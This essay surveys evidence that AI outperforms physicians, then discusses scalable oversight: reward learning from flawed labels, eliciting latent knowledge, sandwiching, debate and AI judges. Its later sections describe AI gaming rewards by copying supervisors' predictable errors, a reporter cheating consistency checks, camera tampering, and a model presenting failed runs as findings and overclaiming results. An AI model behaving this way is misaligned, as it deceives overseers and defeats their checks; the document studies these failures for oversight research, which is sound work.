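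Tu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AMIE could take a patient's history. AMIE and 20 primary care doctors interviewed actors by text chat, using 159 scenarios with known diagnoses. Specialist physicians rated AMIE's consultations higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and its diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'.

The scenarios supply a correct diagnosis, but most of the other criteria, including how well the doctor or AI communicated, have no correct answer. AMIE's lead on those criteria means that specialists preferred its consultations. The format probably helped AMIE, because doctors rarely meet new patients by typing and a language model can write long, considerate replies almost instantly.

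Google has since tried AMIE with real patients. DoNews describes a feasibility study in which 98 people described their symptoms to AMIE from home before a clinic visit, while a physician supervised each conversation live. A feasibility study can show whether such a system is workable, but showing that it outperforms doctors would require an independent final diagnosis for each patient and a comparison with doctors who had attempted the same task.

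### The dispute in *JAMA*

In 2026, Emanuel and Khosla argued in *JAMA* that AI already surpasses physicians on several core tasks. The American Medical Association objected to the reliance on simulations and to the quality of the studies.

The best argument for Emanuel and Khosla's position is that only several large, unrelated flaws could explain away the results. On the journal cases, neither the AI nor the competing doctors set the answers. Reference materials helped the doctors, but they still scored far below the AI, and marking errors can't account for a 47-point lead. The Boston experiment, which used real hospital records and blinded graders, also favored the AI, and EchoNext outperformed cardiologists. The studies also tested older models such as o1, which dates from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

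The Association's objection is strongest on what the simulations leave out. A written case presents in clear sentences what a doctor in a clinic must learn from a patient who may be frightened, confused or unforthcoming. The doctor also notices how the patient walks, breathes and reacts, which a text-based test doesn't score. A larger simulation would have the same problem. These experiments also didn't measure whether patients recovered sooner or avoided harm. Five management cases and doctors' scores taken from earlier studies are weak evidence for a claim about a whole profession.

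Emanuel and Khosla make the stronger case on diagnosis from written information, at least when AI is compared with a generalist working alone. The objection about simulations is a good reason to doubt that AI's lead would be as large in a clinic, but a much weaker reason to think it would disappear on the written task. The Association's doubts are more persuasive on management, because answers there were scored against the experts' opinions.

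DoNews reports that Microsoft plans to have emergency patients in Boston interact directly with MAI-DxO, and to compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. This would remove the objection about written cases. The comparison would still need a way to decide who was right when MAI-DxO and the doctors disagreed.

The table sets these claims beside several from earlier sections.

| Claim | Source of the correct answer | Who marked the answers | Human comparison | What the result supports |
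|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet, pneumonia | Four radiologists and the network itself | No marking needed | The same four radiologists, with the X-ray only | Closer agreement than the average reader; not the best reader |
| Clarity, seizures | Majority of up to seven experts | No marking needed | The same experts, each left out in turn | More sensitive but less specific than a typical expert |
| Embolism software | Agreed results, plus arbiters for disputed scans | Arbiters who saw both answers | One doctor's routine report per scan | Probably fewer mistakes than routine reports |
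| EchoNext, heart disease | Reports of ultrasound scans | No marking needed | 13 cardiologists, with the ECG only | Better than the typical cardiologist at this task |
| MAI-DxO, journal cases | Published diagnosis | o3, checked by Microsoft's physicians (2025 version) | Generalists working alone, with references | Much better than the average generalist |
| o1, emergency patients | Each patient's target diagnosis | Two blinded physicians | Two senior physicians, with written records | At least as good as either physician |
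| o1-preview, management | Experts' marking guide | Two physicians | Doctors' scores from an earlier study | Closer to the experts' guide than the average doctor |
| AMIE, consultations | Diagnosis written into each scenario | Specialist physicians | 20 primary care doctors, by text chat | Better than the average doctor in a text-chat simulation |

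## What does this mean for overseeing AI systems stronger than their supervisors?

A panel's wrong label in a test only lowers a good model's score, but when developers train AI on human judgments, a wrong label changes the model itself.

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each answer it tries and becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that received high rewards. Suppose a developer trains a model to read chest X-rays, with a reward of 1 for matching a panel of radiologists and 0 otherwise. The panel has labelled one X-ray healthy, but the patient has pneumonia behind the heart, where these radiologists tend to miss it. From earlier training on CT results, the model can estimate that 95% of patients with X-rays like this one have pneumonia. It can also estimate that the panel reports pneumonia in only 30% of such X-rays.

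| Model's answer | Chance that it is true | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 95% | 0.3 |
| Healthy | 5% | 0.7 |

The reward depends only on whether the answer matches the panel's. If q is the probability that the panel will report pneumonia, answering "pneumonia" earns q on average and answering "healthy" earns 1 − q. The policy with the highest expected reward is therefore to give the answer the panel is more likely to give.

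As with training labels, rewarding a model for agreeing with the panel does no harm if the panel's mistakes are random and fairly rare, but predictable mistakes are a problem. Suppose the panel is wrong about 100 films in 1,000, and 60 of those mistakes follow a pattern in the images. A model that is always right earns 900 points, while one that learns to predict the panel's answers earns 960 and is wrong about 60 patients.

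Chatbots are often trained on people's ratings of their answers, and a persuasive explanation can change those ratings. This is incorporation bias again, with the added problem that training rewards the model for causing it.

All this describes the policy that would earn the most reward, but training may not find that policy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge* argues that rewards strengthen whatever computations produced the rewarded answer, so a flawed reward doesn't automatically produce a model that exploits the flaws. This is a fair point, since the student models in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments usually surpassed their supervisors. However, further training often led them to copy their supervisors' mistakes.

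### A model that reports what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a more general version of the problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible series of actions. People can't follow the actions, so they approve whichever series has a predicted video that looks good.

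Some of those plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with a camera. The video would still look good, but to forecast it correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a "reporter", a second part with access to those calculations, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two quite different reporters would do well:

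- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's information about the world into human terms.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and says that.

The table gives some invented cases.

| Case | Diamond | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Present | Present | Present | Present |
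| Training: a robber visibly takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Training: glare hides it from the camera | Present | Gone | Present | Gone |
| Later: a plan fakes the video | Gone | Would be "present" | Gone | Present |

The third row is the case of pneumonia behind the heart. The person labelled it wrongly, so the direct translator loses a point for being right. Any mistake like this in the labels favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, however, because perfect labels wouldn't solve the problem either. Without the third row, the two reporters have identical training scores, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one they have.

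One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore most of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would think consistent with the video, then describe the one it chose. Its answers would vary with the state without being any more honest.

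These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it fails. The situation only has to be possible, so they have shown that certain methods are not guaranteed to work, but not that real models become human simulators.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can study this kind of supervision today if they choose the supervisors carefully. Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed it and ran a first experiment. ("Scalable oversight" means supervision that still works when the AI is better than its supervisors.) The design has four steps:

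1. Choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts.
2. Ask non-experts to get reliable answers out of the model, by any method except consulting experts or anything experts have written.
3. When the non-experts are satisfied, have the experts mark the result.
4. Improve the method and repeat, until it works the first time without the experts.

In the experiment, people answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other had five minutes to answer questions about 5,000-word stories, too little time to read them. In both groups, people using the chatbot scored about ten percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

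This was a small trial, with five people in each group. The researchers excluded one person from each group for beating the chatbot without help, so each result rests on four people. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the others. The exclusion was reasonable, since the design is meant to study people who are less capable than the model. Bowman and colleagues also used the benchmarks' existing answer keys in place of experts.

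Sandwiching depends on experts who are more capable than the model and can judge whether the supervision worked. Once the model surpasses them, their grades have the same defect as a panel's reference standard. Suppose the experts are right 90% of the time, and the non-experts try two supervision methods. Method A produces a model that is right 97% of the time and errs independently of the experts. Method B produces a model that predicts the experts' answers perfectly, so it is right 90% of the time. The experts would score method A's model at about 88% and method B's at 100%, so they would recommend method B even though its model is less accurate.

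Information withheld from the supervisors can partly substitute for experts. For example, radiologists could supervise a model that reads X-rays while the researchers keep the patients' CT scans and laboratory results sealed until the end. This design would work even if the model read X-rays better than every radiologist, because the researchers would check the answers against the sealed results instead of relying on experts. The time limit on the stories worked in a similar way, since anyone with half an hour could have read the whole story. But the method only works if someone can find out the answer by other means, and the hardest problem in supervising very capable AI is how to handle tasks where nobody can.

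### When the models disagree with the answer key

People write most of the answer keys for AI benchmarks. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent mistakes are errors in the key. Researchers often find these errors by reviewing questions that strong models "got wrong". This is discrepant analysis, and as in medicine, it misses errors in the key when the model gives the same wrong answer.

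An audit can avoid this by sampling questions at random. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024, published in 2025) had people re-examine 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, whether or not models had agreed with the key. They estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contained an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. These errors included unclear questions and questions with several correct options, as well as wrong answers in the key. With an error rate of several per cent, a difference of one or two points between models near the top of the scale is weak evidence of which is better.

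Some benchmarks also choose questions in a way that raises the share of wrong answers in the key. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the submitted answer. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer. If models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, the filter leaves 190 good questions. Models will rarely give the same wrong answer as the key, so nearly all of the 50 bad questions pass the filter too. The error rate rises from 5% to about 21% before any reviewer sees the questions.

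Reviewers can remove some of these, but evidently not all. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, reported in 2025 that 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research, give or take 3.7 points. Its audit covered these subjects as a whole, not just the questions that later models missed, so the result did not depend on which model disagreed with the exam's answers. But the audit relied partly on an AI system to search the literature, so the result did depend partly on which papers that system selected as relevant.

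Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, began publishing reviews of benchmarks in October 2026 (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) listed the latest verdicts in *The Epoch Brief*: one benchmark verified, three flawed, and four with too little information to judge. Each verdict covers a benchmark as a whole and doesn't show how many of the benchmark's answers are wrong, or whether models reproduce the wrong ones.

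### Checking a model against itself

Supervisors can catch some of a stronger system's errors without knowing the right answers or being better at the task, by looking for answers that can't all be correct. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). A chess program gave opposite evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then worsen, though a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

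Inconsistency sets a minimum error rate, just as disagreement between two readers does. If a model gives two different answers to a share c of questions, its average accuracy can't exceed 1 − c/2. The same limit applies to people. The ophthalmologists who regraded photographs for diabetic eye disease gave the same grade 70.7% of the time, so at most about 85% of those grades can have been correct.

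But a perfectly consistent model can still be very inaccurate. For example, a program that calls every X-ray healthy never contradicts itself. Consistency checks can therefore show that experts or a model are less accurate than people thought, but they can't show that the model is better than the experts. That would require some evidence that the model's consistent answers are also true.

Christiano and colleagues considered a subtler check, which looks for signs that a reporter is reasoning as a person would. In their example, action X in the vault looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. After X, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the AI protecting the diamond, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. A person who doesn't understand X would put both chances at 1%.

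Across many cases involving X, the direct translator reports tampering in 49% and a protected diamond in 1%, with no connection between the two. The human simulator answers as a person would. The diamond looks safe in half of the cases, and a person would consider tampering and protection equally likely explanations, so the simulator reports each in about 25% of all cases. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe. If the two reports were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The missing overlap is a sign of human guesswork, and a developer could penalise it.

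Christiano and colleagues then describe how a reporter could cheat. It could start from the human simulator's answers, search for combinations where such a trace would appear, and adjust the answers until the trace disappeared. Cheating this way would take more computation, so the check might still make training favour honest reporters, but passing it would not prove that a reporter was honest.

### Letting two models argue

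Another proposal is debate. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a person who couldn't have answered the question alone decides which argument is better. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so the judge needs only enough skill to follow the rebuttal. Half of the arguments are deliberately for the wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues consider this an advantage in sandwiching experiments because it gives even a well-behaved model a reason to mislead.

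In 2022, nobody had shown that debate worked. Two years later, Khan and colleagues tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for instance by having a debater write several arguments and submitting the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made the judges more accurate, which was encouraging because it could easily have made them less accurate.

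These judges lacked information more than ability. A debater could settle a dispute about a story by quoting the relevant line, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. In a dispute over a scan or a long mathematical argument, there may be no line that a layperson could recognise as decisive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the judge couldn't see the text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model, results were mixed, and debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. This second case is closer to supervising a system that is better than its supervisors.

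Both studies also needed an answer key to check whether the judges had chosen correctly. Without one, a debate can still produce a verdict, but researchers cannot measure how often such verdicts are right.

### AI judges with the same blind spots

Human judgment is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have one model mark another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges favour models that resemble them. They measured resemblance in much the same way as kappa, but allowed for the fact that two accurate models will often agree just by both being right:

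similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. Take two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions. They would both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on about 1%, so they should agree on 65%. If they actually agree on 83%, their similarity is about 0.5. (The full version uses the probabilities that a model gives to every option.)

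Nine models then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions. The judges had no answer key, but the researchers could compare their marks with the 39 models' multiple-choice results on the same questions. The judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, which had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had scored 51%.

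Across all the judges, marks and similarity had an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is expected, because better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble good judges. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. This is still a substantial bias, so choosing a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee neutrality. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher marks.

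They also compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did with other data, that more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, even when different companies had built them. The problem therefore seems to grow as models improve, which is when people have the most reason to let AI do the marking.

Adding more judges helps much less than it appears to. Suppose five AI judges are each right 90% of the time:

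| | Errors independent | All five share a blind spot covering 8% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict is right | 99.1% | 92.0% |
| All five agree | 59% | 90% |
| Share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong | About 0.002% | 9% |

In the second column, a developer who had people review only the split verdicts would examine a tenth of the cases and miss the whole blind spot. Unanimity looks reassuring in both columns, and the developer can't tell from the verdicts alone which column applies.

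Models can also prefer their own work. An earlier study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising summaries it had written. An AI judge may also overlook mistakes it would have made itself. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A judge with the same weakness could have accepted the write-up.

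If AI judges provide the reward, training encourages models to learn the judges' preferences. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz believes this has happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he describes the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one experienced user's impression, but the pneumonia example would lead us to expect the same result with an AI grader in place of the panel.

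### Proofs, measurements and forecasts

A few kinds of work can be checked by a method that doesn't depend on the judges' tastes. Mathematicians, for example, can write a proof in a formal language that lets a simple program check every step. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how confident the writing sounds. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic used its new model to produce a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Because a program can check that proof, people who couldn't have written it can still rely on it.

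They do have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. That is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. It would be far harder for a claim such as "this medical advice is safe". Experts would first have to define "safe" in symbols, and if their definition left out some kind of harm, the checker would approve a proof that ignored that harm.

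Measurement can play a similar part in engineering. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique that would improve a model as much as a technique from a recent human paper they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that improvement, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". An evaluator who relied on the models' own accounts would have rated them more highly, but the researchers could measure the improvement.

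Forecasts can also be checked without relying on the panel's judgment, if the forecaster can't affect the outcome. An AI and a panel can both state the probability that a drug trial will succeed, and the trial's result later shows which was closer. Chance has a large influence on any single forecast, so a fair comparison needs many. If the AI is closer in 60% of its disagreements with the panel, about 100 disagreements are needed before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Collecting that many is manageable for events a year away, but the results of predictions about the next 30 years would come too late to use in training.

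The condition about not affecting the outcome gets harder to meet as AI systems do more. The AI in the vault also faces a test against reality, because the cameras show whether the diamond is there, but it can pass either by protecting the diamond or by tampering with the cameras. A hospital that rewarded an AI for low recorded complication rates could have the same problem if the AI also helped write the records.

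### How far can oversight rest on such checks?

A supervisor doesn't have to be better than the AI, or even very accurate, as long as the AI can't predict or influence the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the X-ray model is rewarded for agreeing with the panel, which is right 90% of the time. Most of the panel's mistakes are predictable, so the model's best policy is to repeat those mistakes. Now suppose the reward comes from an outside test that is right only 75% of the time, with mistakes that are unrelated to anything in the image. A true answer earns 0.75 on average and a false one 0.25, so the best policy is to tell the truth every time, although training would need more cases to overcome the noise.

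A crude but unbiased measure of real outcomes can therefore be better for training an AI system than the judgments of a good panel. Developers can also use it to audit cheaper checks, such as AI judges. If a developer obtains real outcomes for a random sample of cases, including those on which every AI judge agreed, the sample will reveal any large blind spot the judges share. For a blind spot covering 8% of cases, as in the table of five judges, a sample of 100 should contain about eight examples.

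The sceptical reading starts with tasks that never produce an outcome to check the AI against. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people need scalable oversight for tasks they struggle to evaluate, so they will also struggle to tell whether the oversight worked. It adds that if an AI trained this way seems to be misbehaving, its supervisors may have found a real fault or may have failed to understand a good decision. Using another AI as the overseer doesn't solve this problem, because that AI may have hidden biases, or a more capable one may exploit it.

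Success on checkable tasks is also limited evidence that a model will be truthful on other tasks. A model could learn to give true answers where a proof checker or a later outcome will test them, and to say what people already believe everywhere else. It would have a perfect record on every audited case. This is the human simulator again, except that its answers are true on questions that something can check, rather than on questions that people find easy. Nobody has shown that models generally learn this, but a good record on checkable questions can't rule it out.

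The sceptics are right that none of these methods can certify a system in every respect, but most of them are better at finding faults than at proving there are none, and finding faults is a large part of supervision. Consistency checks found a strong chess program contradicting itself, and measured results showed that the models' claims about their research were exaggerated. An audit with real outcomes can compare two training methods even when it can't measure how good either is in absolute terms. The checks work best while the AI is only slightly ahead of its supervisors, who can then still follow most arguments and recognise many mistakes once someone points them out.

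Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* bases a strategy on a similar idea. It predicts that people will eventually be unable to control sufficiently capable systems, and that one of the main options will be to let AIs manage the risks, including aligning their successors. It argues that this is safest with AIs only slightly more capable than the job requires. The AIs would have to be free of hidden plans against their developers and good enough at tasks such as alignment research and strategic decisions. Proof checkers can help with little of that. For example, experts themselves disagree about whether an AI has made a good strategic decision, and the outcome may take years to arrive.
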